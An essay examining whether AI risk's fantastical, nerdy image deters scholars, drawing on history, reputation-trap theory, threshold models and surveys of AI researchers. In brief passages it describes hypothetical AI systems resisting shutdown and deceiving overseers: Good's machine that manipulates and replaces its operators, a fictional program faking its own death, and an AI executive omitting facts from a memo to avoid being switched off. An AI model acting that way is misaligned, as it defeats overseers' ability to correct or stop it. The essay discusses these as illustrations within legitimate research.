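# Does AI risk's fantastical and nerdy image keep serious scholars away?

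## What is the concern, and who has raised it?

Researchers who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have long suspected that so few of their colleagues join them because the subject sounds like science fiction and people connect it with an odd crowd, which puts off scholars with a reputation to lose. Critch and Krueger (2020), AI researchers then at Berkeley and Montreal, gave one of the plainer versions of this explanation in the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long research agenda on technical problems that might bear on whether humanity survives AI. They wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that discussed the extinction question explicitly and at length, and they offered some historical reasons. One was that the idea first became popular "as a science-fiction trope rather than a topic of serious inquiry".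 They added that recent press reports relied heavily on the same sensational images, "a deterrent for some academics".

Critch and Krueger put this cautiously. They wrote "some academics", gave no count, and placed the point last in a list of four reasons. The other three have little to do with image. Human survival involves so many present and future parties that a single researcher can hardly pursue it. Computer science had no custom of writing about the harm a new technology might do. And most work that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems of safety and ethics, which are more concrete, so researchers tend to explain their work in terms of those. A reader could accept these three reasons and still think that the science-fiction image hardly mattered.

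### What the terms cover

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, especially because people lose control of it. It is one candidate for an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its best-known part, alignment, is research on how to make systems pursue what people intend. This leaves open whose intentions count. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, call a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

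AI safety research only partly overlaps with concern about human extinction. Critch and Krueger point out that self-driving cars can kill individual people, but in their view neither the cars nor the other AI systems in use in 2020 could threaten the species. A safety technique developed for the cars might carry over to far more capable systems, or it might not, and create a false sense of security. Any test of whether AI risk's image keeps scholars away has to account for this overlap. Somebody can spend a career in AI safety without mentioning extinction, so growth in the number of safety papers would not by itself show that scholars had stopped avoiding AI risk.

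### The fantastical image and the nerdy image

The complaint about image mixes two judgements. "Fantastical" describes the claims as too far beyond anything known to deserve a scholar's time, and "nerdy" describes the people who make them and their subculture.

The astronomer Martin Rees once made the first kind of judgement about the singularity, the supposed moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. In his book *Our Final Century*, as Burden et al. recount, he put two of its prophets, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. He compared their belief to the Rapture, the event in which some Christians expect God to carry the faithful off to heaven. Burden et al. are sympathetic to the field, and they nevertheless call this scepticism perfectly reasonable, since the early ideas had neither a formal framework nor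 observations behind them. (Rees later helped to found Cambridge's centre for the study of such risks.)

People can also judge the field nerdy without having an opinion about machines. In 2015 Dylan Matthews, a columnist at Vox, attended a conference of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of AI safety. NextBillion reprinted his article as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised his complaint that white men from the technology industry dominated the movement, and that its "computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world.

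Others describe this wariness in religious terms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models. She likened academics' wariness to the suspicion "you have about someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that around 2016, when he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they answered politely and went on to talk about their own work. He felt they were treating him as a member of a cult.

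A hostile critic can make both judgements at once. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accuses writers on advanced AI of making vague and unfounded claims. He also suspects that scientists' and engineers' taste for science fiction's "nerdy" armchair adventures indicates a lack of feeling for the real world, and he repeats an old jibe about the singularity, "the rapture of the geeks", which insults both the idea and its believers.

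But the nerdy image and the fantastical one can have opposite effects, even on the same person. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* discusses a 2025 book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The reviewer, a self-described bookish nerd, feels drawn to the community around them partly for that reason. But its apparent obsession with AI apocalypse puts the reviewer off more than anything except polyamory. The reviewer still resolves to give the arguments a fair trial because the people seem intelligent and honest.

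Better evidence might make the claims look less fantastical without making anyone like the people behind them, and a more respectable messenger might do the reverse. If a claim seems wild and unsupported, that is an ordinary reason to work on something else. The oddness of its defenders is a worse reason, though not a worthless one. Transformer warns that people who live, work and date within a few buildings in a few cities may mistake groupthink for truth, and if they do, their claims are less reliable. Transformer has its own link to this community, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has strong ties to effective altruism.

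### Four claims inside the concern

The concern says a good deal more than that AI risk has a bad name. It consists of four claims:

1. AI risk has a fantastical and nerdy image among scholars.
2. The image, and not the quality of the arguments, keeps experts away.
3. Their absence makes the field less credible.
4. Somebody can do something about it.

There is little dispute that AI risk has had this image, since friends and enemies of the field describe it in much the same words, but how widely academics share it depends on the period. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". In the same article, Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors in the field, have risen about twentyfold in three years. It is unclear whether the new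 popularity extends to talk of extinction.

The image's effect on experts is much harder to establish, because an expert who stays away for fear of ridicule looks, from outside, the same as one who finds the arguments weak or prefers other problems. Krueger's account shows the difficulty. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay for New Scientist, he recalls assuming at first that AI researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. Ten years in the field persuaded him that the main reasons were cultural and historical. He writes that, after several cycles of hype and disappointment, most researchers had stopped asking what would follow if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries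 as science fiction.

Only the last step in that story concerns image. The narrowing came earlier, and it looks more like discouragement than embarrassment. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the technical literature, offers a simpler explanation for the early neglect, which is that the prevailing belief put the risks of autonomous AI far in the future. That belief may have been mistaken, but it was a judgement about the subject itself, and it gave people a reason to work on something else even if they had no fear for their reputations.

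Critch and Krueger take AI risk seriously, as do many others who blame its image. The theory is comfortable for them because it lets them explain rejection without finding fault in their own arguments. It may still be true, but better evidence would come from the people who stayed away. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* provides some, reporting that academics knew they might not be able to publish such work, or might not be taken seriously by their peers. These are examples of reputational harm, in which a scholar loses standing, jobs, funding or collaborators by association with a subject. But scholars risk such harm in any field without established journals and posts, whether or not it seems fantastical or nerdy.

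Peer review, credentials and long training are slow, but they earn scientists a great deal of public trust. Transformer argues that safety researchers who built their own institutions and published on their own forums gave up that source of credibility. Avoidance by experts can also sustain itself, if they avoid a subject because it looks disreputable and it looks disreputable because they avoid it. The philosopher Huw Price calls such a subject a reputation trap. Some of the distance, however, comes from safety researchers themselves. When Krueger asked those outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

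*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that hardly any scholarly publications develop the case against existential risk from AI rigorously and systematically, although the popular press is full of objections. This may be because the subject's image frightened off sceptics as well as believers, or because sceptics thought the subject deserved no more than a newspaper column.

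Critch and Krueger said little about remedies, only that researchers should move past the shallow treatments toward "more deliberate and analytical methods". Other people have hoped that careful language or famous allies would help. All such advice depends on the claim that the field's image keeps experts away. If they stayed away because they found the arguments poor, a better image will not bring them back, or at least it shouldn't.

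### From Turing to the AI researchers

The statement that fiction came first is fair as a history of what the public heard, but it needs some correction as a history of the ideas. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compiled a timeline of early arguments that AI might be a catastrophic risk. It begins in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who saw machines becoming humanity's successors and recommended "war to the death" against them. Four of the thirteen dated entries up to 1993 lead with a play or a piece of fiction, and most of the others give arguments by scientists and engineers.

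In a 1951 BBC talk, Alan Turing said that once machines could think they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. He may have been only half in earnest, but even he, the founder of the field, expected the idea to sound heretical. He titled the talk "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" and illustrated the takeover by pointing to *Erewhon*, a satirical novel by Samuel Butler.

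I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, made the argument that much later writing relies on. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, and added: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

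By 1970 he was calling for an association to study the matter, and he hoped people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He had also seen, as Muehlhauser records, that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

Good doesn't fit easily with the theory about image. He had the credentials that the subject supposedly lacked, yet the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) observed in *The Singularity* that Good's article went largely unappreciated at the time. Perhaps the subject already sounded too fantastical, but the limits of 1960s computers may be enough to explain the response.

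Novelists meanwhile kept the ideas in circulation. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm end up lobotomising those who resist. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program fakes its own death so that it can gather power in secret. Philosophers later analysed both situations, so the fantastical image comes partly from the fact that some of the central worries about AI appeared in fiction first. Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity", wrote science fiction himself, but his influential 1993 essay, which warned of the physical extinction of humanity, was nonfiction. Kurzweil, a futurist who was far more optimistic, predicted that the singularity would come in 2045.

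The nerdy image dates from the following years. An email list of futurists, the Extropians, had started in 1991, and Muehlhauser credits it with hundreds of discussions that developed ideas Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later published. In 2000 Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. It first aimed to build a safe superintelligent AI, and only later turned to the dangers of AI built by others. Much of the early writing appeared on LessWrong, the main website of what its members call the rationalist community, so few people saw it unless they were already looking for it.

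Philosophers were the first to give the subject a place in universities. Bostrom published on superintelligence from 1998 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2003 he described a machine that turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory because its only goal is to make paperclips. Chalmers became more closely involved after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. His resulting paper restates Good's argument as a series of premises: there will be human-level AI, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Each premise assumes that no disaster or deliberate prevention intervenes. Opponents then have to identify a false premise rather than express general disbelief.

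Chalmers thought it was a shame that academics had resisted the idea, and suggested that "perhaps" its highly speculative flavour was to blame. This is an early, tentative version of the claim that AI risk's image keeps scholars away. In a footnote, he listed only four academic exceptions: Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Douglas Hofstadter and Hans Moravec.

Leading AI researchers were slower to speak publicly about AI risk. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, Stuart Russell, co-author of the main textbook on AI, began doing so at a conference panel in 2013. In 2020, Critch and Krueger were still trying to explain why technical research agendas paid so little attention to extinction.

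## How can a subject's image keep experts away?

One expert avoids AI risk because she fears guilt by association. Another comes to believe that the danger is real but never mentions it at work. Others worry that talk of catastrophe will hurt AI research as a whole, or feel they would be out of place among the people who work on the subject. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for another.

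### Contagion

In 2012, Huw Price and Martin Rees were planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that he remarked at the time that people regarded some of the issues they wanted it to study as "a bit flakey".

The reputation trap, as he later described it, works on two groups of people. Outsiders have the standing to judge the evidence, but they avoid the subject because colleagues may start to see a scholar who approaches it with an open mind as a crank. Insiders already have that reputation, and other scientists give it more weight than any evidence they produce.

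Price developed this idea from the case of cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear reactions can happen near room temperature. He thinks the reasoning that keeps scientists away from such subjects is circular. They ignore new results because they "know" the subject is pseudoscience, and they know this because earlier attempts failed, which is what the new results call into question. He adds that scientists have trouble even asking whether they exclude too much, because anyone who raises the question on behalf of a disreputable subject starts to look disreputable too.

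He has some direct reason to apply the idea to AI. In 2017 the Cambridge centre held a workshop on risk and the culture of science, and invited several researchers who felt they had run into reputational trouble in their own work. The organisers called them their mavericks. Their controversial fields included nanotechnology risk, geoengineering, cold fusion and AI risk. So at least some people who worked on AI risk thought the subject had hurt their reputations, though a handful of invited speakers can't show how common this was.

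Much of Price's other evidence is personal. A journalist proposed one of his essays on cold fusion for an annual collection of Australian science writing, and a physicist on the committee vetoed it. Price saw the veto as another example of the trap, and perhaps it was, but the physicist may simply have thought the essay was wrong. Price also tells readers that if they find him flakey for writing about the subject, their reaction is a symptom of the trap, at least if they haven't studied the evidence themselves. He needs that qualification because otherwise every rejection would confirm the theory. With it, one can at least check whether people who know the evidence well reject a subject as firmly as people who know only its name.

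Better evidence of what established scholars fear comes from psychology. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* reports what professors thought would happen if they openly shared their beliefs about empirical questions. Attacks on social media worried them most, with an average score of 64. Ostracism by peers scored 55, stigma or insulting labels 53, career-damaging bias 45, and getting fired only 18. Answers varied greatly between professors, but those without tenure were not significantly more worried about losing their jobs than those with it. If AI researchers are at all similar, job security would not do much to free them to speak openly, because they would fear their colleagues more than their employers.

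### A survey on another ridiculed subject

Unidentified aerial phenomena, formerly called UFOs, have a worse reputation among academics than AI risk ever had. In 2023 Marissa Yingling and colleagues published a survey of university faculty's views on them. According to The Register's *Nearly 1 in 5 academics admit close encounters of the anomalous kind* (2023), 1,460 tenured and tenure-track faculty at 144 major research universities took part, and nearly one in five reported an experience with something of the kind. About 64% thought it very important or absolutely essential for academics to take part in research on the subject.

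University of Virginia's *Despite Stigma, UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They’ve Had Strange Sightings* quotes Bell, a co-author, calling the topic "historically 'taboo'" and says the team was curious about what scholars might think but not say aloud. Yingling and colleagues suggest that many faculty may be cautiously willing to engage with UFO research, particularly if people they consider reputable in their own field do so first. We would expect this if contagion were at work, since the same professor would avoid the subject when only cranks study it but might join in once a respected colleague had.

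Still, people who find the subject interesting were probably more likely to answer the questionnaire, and Yingling and colleagues call for larger and more diverse samples. Someone can also think that academics should investigate strange sightings without wanting to do it themselves. The figures are not evidence about whether there is anything in the sky to find.

### Silence among colleagues

Price's outsider has never examined the evidence. In 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI described a machine learning researcher who has heard the arguments for AI risk and finds them convincing, but tells hardly anyone. Bensinger was responding to a suggestion that nobody had yet explained the case clearly enough. He thought an enormous number of introductions already existed, and that the problem was how slowly people in the field learn that others have changed their minds.

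He gave several reasons for this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, sounds weird, and researchers don't want to sound like weird outsiders. Their peers may take such talk as an attack on the field and its status. Taking AGI seriously might also lead to forecasting technology decades ahead or holding back research because of its effects on society, which is foreign to the way most scientists work. A researcher who accepts the arguments has no institution to turn to and no established, respectable way to respond, so she feels nervous and alone. Bensinger thought salaries were only a small factor, because researchers could say much more about AGI without coming close to having to quit.

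Bensinger also noticed that researchers want AI to sound powerful, because that makes their own work sound important, but they also want to sound like serious scientists, which is easier if they play AI down. He believed that nobody could speak accurately and concretely about the future of AI without sounding like science fiction, so people find ways to avoid being concrete. They argue about whether "AGI" is the right label. They mention curing cancer but not how AI would do it or what would happen to medicine afterwards. They say the large effects will come "someday", or that a scientist's job is to do research and not to think about the future.

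In his account, even arguing that AGI is more than a century away counts as irresponsible speculation. The same embarrassment would silence sceptics too, because a researcher who thinks AI risk is nonsense would have to discuss the distant future in detail to show why. This may be one reason why rigorous scholarly arguments against AI risk are so scarce.

Bensinger thought the core problem was that people were unsure whether their private thoughts fell inside the Overton window, the range of opinions that one can voice in a group without losing standing. He denied that it was informed disagreement, and he advised people to be much blunter. But he did not count how many people felt this way, and he would have to know what silent people think to establish his claim. He also worked for an organisation whose arguments were at issue.

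Someone who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab replied with a rather different explanation. Raising AGI safety over lunch there was a faux pas because it distracted people, implied that their work did harm, and suggested that the speaker might belong to the LessWrong crowd and have dubious politics. This supports Bensinger. But the former lab researcher doubted that most engineers reach moral views through argument, and thought they mainly take up the concerns that people around them reward. If that is right, many of those who stayed silent had never formed a view they could hide.

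### One hundred researchers

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed that a group's behaviour can reveal little about what its members want. He used a riot as his example, but he meant the model to cover any choice between two actions where the costs or benefits depend on how many others have chosen each. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for him.

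Suppose that 100 AI researchers all privately think AI risk deserves open discussion, but each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must say so before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1. Two have now spoken, so the one with threshold 2 speaks, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

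Now suppose the researcher who needed 1 other speaker is slightly more cautious and needs 2. The first researcher still speaks, but one speaker is no longer enough to bring in anyone else, so the other ninety-nine stay silent.

Let N(k) be the number of researchers with a threshold of k or less. If k people have spoken so far, N(k) will have spoken after the next round, and the process stops at the first k for which N(k) = k. In the original group, N(k) is k + 1 for every k below 100, so another person always joins. In the altered group, N(1) = 1, so the process stops after one person has spoken. The change raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51.

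A journalist would describe the first group as a profession in alarm and the second as one eccentric with 99 calm colleagues. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer individual dispositions from what a group does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a starker case, in which every member of a group has a threshold of 1. Nobody ever acts, even though each member would act as soon as one other person did.

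So silence is weak evidence of disbelief. It is also weak evidence of hidden belief, because 99 researchers who thought the whole idea absurd would be just as quiet. A researcher's threshold for speaking depends on both how convinced they are and how much they have to lose, so one who is fully convinced but has a lot to lose may wait as long as a secure colleague who is only half convinced. It isn't much easier to tell what researchers believe when many of them speak up, because some of those who speak late may believe no more than they did before and have merely noticed that speaking is now safe.

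The example exaggerates how much such a process depends on single individuals. When Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a small chance of acting too early, or of failing to act when the threshold was met, most of that dependence disappeared, because occasional slips carried the group past the gap. The effect was stronger in larger groups, where someone is more likely to slip. AI is a large field, and researchers do say unguarded things at conferences. If most of them had needed only one or two others to go first, a stray remark should eventually have led them to speak. A long silence in a big field therefore suggests that thresholds were fairly high, or that people who might have encouraged one another worked in different places and never heard each other. It doesn't show whether high thresholds came from disbelief in the claims or from a sense that speaking could harm them.

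Each researcher in the example could know exactly what her colleagues think and still not want to be the second to speak. Pluralistic ignorance is a further problem, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. Macy and Evtushenko list it among the usual explanations for why collective behaviour is so hard to predict, and it could easily arise in a lab where everyone avoids the topic at lunch. To detect it, a survey would have to ask AI researchers both for their own opinions and for how common they think the view is among their colleagues, and those estimates would have to turn out too low.

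### Protecting the discipline

Researchers who don't worry about their own reputations may still worry about AI's. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists objections to concern about AI risk, including one he labels "Keep it Quiet", which holds that public talk of danger may reduce research funding, bring in government regulation, and set off another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. Some people also worry about the field's reputation. Yampolskiy reports that after an earlier paper discussed how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, several senior researchers contacted its authors, worried about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research.

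This works differently from Price's contagion. A researcher who wants the subject kept quiet may have read the arguments and even agree with them. She may talk freely about it with friends and object only when it reaches newspapers or funders. It would not reassure her if a distinguished colleague took it up, because a famous name would make the damage to AI worse.

Yampolskiy also suspects many AI researchers of what he calls "Terminator-aversion". Newspapers sensationalise AI safety, and researchers come to connect every mention of AI risk with Hollywood pseudoscience, sometimes without noticing. If he is right, a researcher who has seen many bad articles about killer robots may not read far enough into a careful argument about AI risk to find out that it is different.

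All of this is conjecture by an advocate, Yampolskiy, who writes that such aversion is "likely" but doesn't measure it. He classifies both "Keep it Quiet" and the media problem as biased objections, and he thinks it is hard for a sharp person to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. Anyone who believes that will tend to look for motives when such a person disagrees.

One of his own examples can be explained in two ways. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, considered worries about losing control of AI. The panel was sceptical of what it called the radical views of futurists and science-fiction authors, and it recommended telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were. It may have been protecting AI's reputation, or its members may have been giving their honest opinion because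 they thought the public should hear it.

Believers in AI risk can also use the fear of disgrace. Yampolskiy lists ways to prevent what he considers misinformation about superintelligence, including the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion to "create reputation costs". That would give sceptics a reason to keep quiet, so their silence would be hard to interpret too.

### Who feels at home

People may also stay away from a field because they don't expect to fit in, even if they don't fear for anyone's reputation. The best-known experiments on this concern computer science. For *Ambient Belonging* (2009), Cheryan, Plaut and colleagues furnished a small classroom in Stanford's computer science building in two ways. On some days it held things that students associate with computer scientists, such as a Star Trek poster, comics, video game boxes, soda cans and computer parts. On other days it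 held a nature poster, art, water bottles, coffee mugs and general-interest books. Students who weren't majoring in computer science came in one at a time. The experimenter told them to ignore the stuff in the room, left them alone for about a minute, and later gave them a questionnaire on their interest in computer science.

Cheryan and colleagues analysed the answers of 39 students, 22 of them women. In the room with Star Trek objects, women were less interested in computer science than men were. In the plainer room, the women's average interest was slightly higher than the men's, but not significantly so. The room did not reliably affect the men's interest.

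It is tempting to conclude that the posters drove women away, but a comparison with other students complicates this. Cheryan and colleagues asked 62 students who had seen neither room how much they had considered majoring in computer science, on a scale from 1 to 7. The women among them averaged 1.70. Women in the stereotypical room averaged 1.17, which is not significantly lower, and women in the plain room averaged 3.40, which is significantly higher. So the plain room attracted women, while the geeky one may only have matched what they already expected. (Oddly, the women rated both rooms as about equally "geeky".)

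In a second experiment, 34 women imagined choosing between two teams at a company. Both teams were all women and offered the same pay, hours and tasks, but one had a room full of stereotypical objects. Twenty-seven of the women chose the other team. Those who saw the stereotypical team as more masculine were less keen to join it, and a weaker sense of belonging seemed to explain the link. In this experiment, however, the statistics fitted about as well when Cheryan and colleagues treated belonging as a result of interest. *Computing Whether She Belongs* describes later experiments with school pupils in which girls' interest changed with the classroom and boys' did not. The girls' lower sense of belonging explained the gap in interest even after allowing for their expectations of success and how useful they thought the course would be.

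These experiments tested pupils and undergraduates, not established scholars, and none of them involved AI risk. Machine learning professors are used to computer parts and science fiction fans, so they are unlikely to be put off by either. The objects also had no such effect on men, who are the majority in AI research, so a nerdy image is a poor explanation for why senior AI researchers stay away from AI risk. It might matter more for women at the start of their careers and for people AI safety would have to recruit from other fields, such as lawyers, economists and social scientists. Cheryan and colleagues suggest that computer scientists who fit the stereotype, whether men or women, may be worse at recruiting women than those who don't. If this is also true in AI safety, the field's most devoted members may not be the best people to recruit others.

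### How the absence of experts sustains itself

A doctoral student who wants to work on AI risk needs a supervisor, referees for her papers, and eventually a hiring committee that can judge them. If hardly anyone with the right credentials works on the subject, the committee has to rely on the subject's reputation, which is poor partly because so few qualified people work on it. Her supervisor expects this and advises her, perhaps rightly, to choose something else. The next student then finds just as few experts and gets the same advice.

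The loop also affects who joins the field. Price, drawing on the historian Thomas Kuhn's picture of science, says that reputation traps deter all but the most reckless or brilliant critics. Outsiders find it hard to tell the reckless from the brilliant. A field that recruits mainly people who care little about academic standing will look stranger than it would from its arguments alone, and some of that strangeness will be real.

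A loop like this can't show that the original avoidance was unfair, since it would keep scholars out of astrology just as well. It can also run in the other direction, because each reputable person who joins makes it easier for the next to justify joining. The faculty in the aerial phenomena survey, who seemed more willing to take part if reputable colleagues did, would be easy to recruit once a few such colleagues had begun.

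A scholar who speaks early about AI risk bears the reputational harm herself but shares any benefit from a better discussion with everyone who kept quiet, so it makes sense for her to let somebody else go first. AI as a discipline may lose money and goodwill if the public becomes alarmed, but it may lose far more if the danger is real and its experts have not prepared for it. When scholars stay quiet, the safety field loses recruits, peer reviewers and a chance to be heard, along with critics who would have caught its mistakes.

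## What do AI researchers say kept them away?

Most AI researchers of the 2010s neither worked on AI risk nor said much about it. They may never have heard the arguments, they may have found them unconvincing, or the subject's image may have put them off.

These explanations predict different things. If researchers hadn't heard the arguments, few could describe them, and some would change their minds or their work after hearing them. If they had considered the arguments and were unpersuaded, they would have specific objections and raise the same ones in private as in public. If the image put them off, more would admit to accepting the arguments in a confidential interview than at work. They would probably also underestimate how many colleagues agreed with them, and at least some would mention embarrassment or their careers if asked why they stayed away.

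These explanations are hard to separate in practice. A researcher who takes AI risk for science fiction won't read about it, so she will appear in a survey as unfamiliar with the arguments. Another, who dislikes the people involved, settles for the first objection he thinks of and appears as someone who disagrees. Evidence that researchers don't know the arguments, or disagree with them, therefore doesn't show whether the image played a part, unless the researchers also explain why they never looked further.

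### Ninety-seven interviews

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, and published the transcripts and an analysis on a website called *Interviews*. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. This sample is better than most because it didn't start from people already interested in AI risk, though those who agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes may still have been more curious than those who declined. The group was also rather young, with 38 doctoral students and only three full professors, so it included few eminent scholars with a lot of standing to lose.

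The conversations led up to two arguments. Gates asked each researcher to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Such intentions are hard to translate into mathematical goals that a machine can optimise, and this may remain so. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

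The other argument Gates asked about was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure people don't shut them off or limit them, and that this too is dangerous. Suppose the AI chief executive's plans keep failing because people switch it off, and it has to submit a one-page memo to get their approval for a plan. It could do better at its task by leaving some information out of the memo. To have this incentive, it would only need a goal that it can't reach while switched off, not a survival instinct.

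Fifty-five of the 95 researchers who responded to the claim about designers' intentions called it valid at some point in the interview, and 55 of 91 said the same of the claim about shutdown. These figures are somewhat generous, because the analysts counted anyone who ever called a claim valid as accepting it, and at least 18 people called the claim about intentions both valid and invalid in the same interview. Even so, more than half of this roughly random group of machine learning researchers were willing to grant a central argument for AI risk. Only three of the 97 said they already worked on such problems, so disagreement can't fully explain why so few do.

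Unfamiliarity seems to have been part of what kept researchers away. About three quarters of them had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the claim about designers' intentions, 30 had never heard of alignment. Researchers can't easily avoid a field for its reputation if they don't know it exists, although some of the 30 may have seen newspaper stories about killer robots and looked no further.

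Many others disagreed. Some expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or to catch dangerous behaviour in testing. Others thought nobody would design a system's goals that way. About 22% believed humanity would never build AGI. Of the 75% who said at some point that it would, more expected it in 50 to 200 years than within 50 years. None of those who ruled AGI out expressed interest in working on alignment, though Gates seldom asked them. Researchers who don't expect AGI in their lifetimes have enough reason to study something else, whatever their colleagues think of the subject.

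The interviews contain much less evidence of deterrence. Gates asked many of the researchers, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment, and sometimes what it would take for them or their colleagues to do so. Of the 55 who gave some kind of answer, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of these said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said that it was not their problem to address, that they had other priorities and skills, that they would want to see examples of alignment failures in current systems, or that they were too far from the forefront of AI.

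Reputation is not among these common answers. "Incentives" could include it, since a publication or a job is an incentive, and *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* reported worries about publishing and being taken seriously. People may also be reluctant to tell a stranger that they are afraid of looking silly, when "It isn't my area" is a more dignified answer and often true.

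Researchers who accepted the argument were hardly more willing to work on alignment than those who rejected it. Among the 50 who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the claim about designers' intentions said no to alignment research, as did 69% of those who rejected it. This suggests that better arguments alone may not be enough to bring researchers in. But Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, so the sceptics who did answer were probably the friendlier ones.

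Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a rank correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). They also tended to have a higher h-index, which measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. One would expect the opposite if people with good positions had found the subject too embarrassing to consider. However, the analysts compared many variables and did not correct for the chance that some would match by accident. Agreeing with an argument in a private interview is also much easier than agreeing with it in front of a department.

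Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and asked two yes-or-no questions about the effects of the conversation. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said the conversation had led them to do something new in their work. If an hour's conversation affected half the researchers who replied for months, many of them had probably not thought much about the subject before.

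The 51% does not show how many people were persuaded, because Gates did not ask in which direction their beliefs had moved. People who had rejected the claim about designers' intentions were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it. Some of them may have softened their views, and others may have worked out better objections. None of the thirteen people who had been potentially interested in alignment research reported doing anything new at work.

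All of this rests on what people said about themselves to someone they had met. Some may have answered "yes" to a friendly email out of politeness, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else for an hour. Interviewees could also easily have guessed what the interviewer was interested in. Gates (2022) remarked in a talk on the interim results (*Risks from advanced AI June 2022*) that the talk's title, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", could as well have mentioned risks from advanced AI, since that was its real focus. One other person sorted most of the interviewees' remarks into categories, and Gates did not check all of the sorting.

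### Guesses about colleagues

Gates also asked some of the researchers how they would like to change their colleagues' attitudes to AI. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wished that their colleagues cared more about ethics or safety. If many people in a field privately wish this, some of them may be wrong about how much the others care, although perhaps these colleagues really didn't care.

A survey from the same year, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements. Respondents then guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each one, choosing among five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Comparing the two sets of answers could reveal pluralistic ignorance.

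Michael and colleagues wrote that a young researcher may avoid a topic she considers important if she thinks that the community doesn't value it and that reviewers will reject her papers. This is a modest version of the concern about image, and it doesn't depend on the topic seeming like science fiction.

Four of the statements dealt with AGI and major risks. A narrow majority agreed that understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Another narrow majority thought recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. A substantial minority thought it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. So in the early summer of 2022, many language researchers were willing to say in an academic survey that the subject deserved attention.

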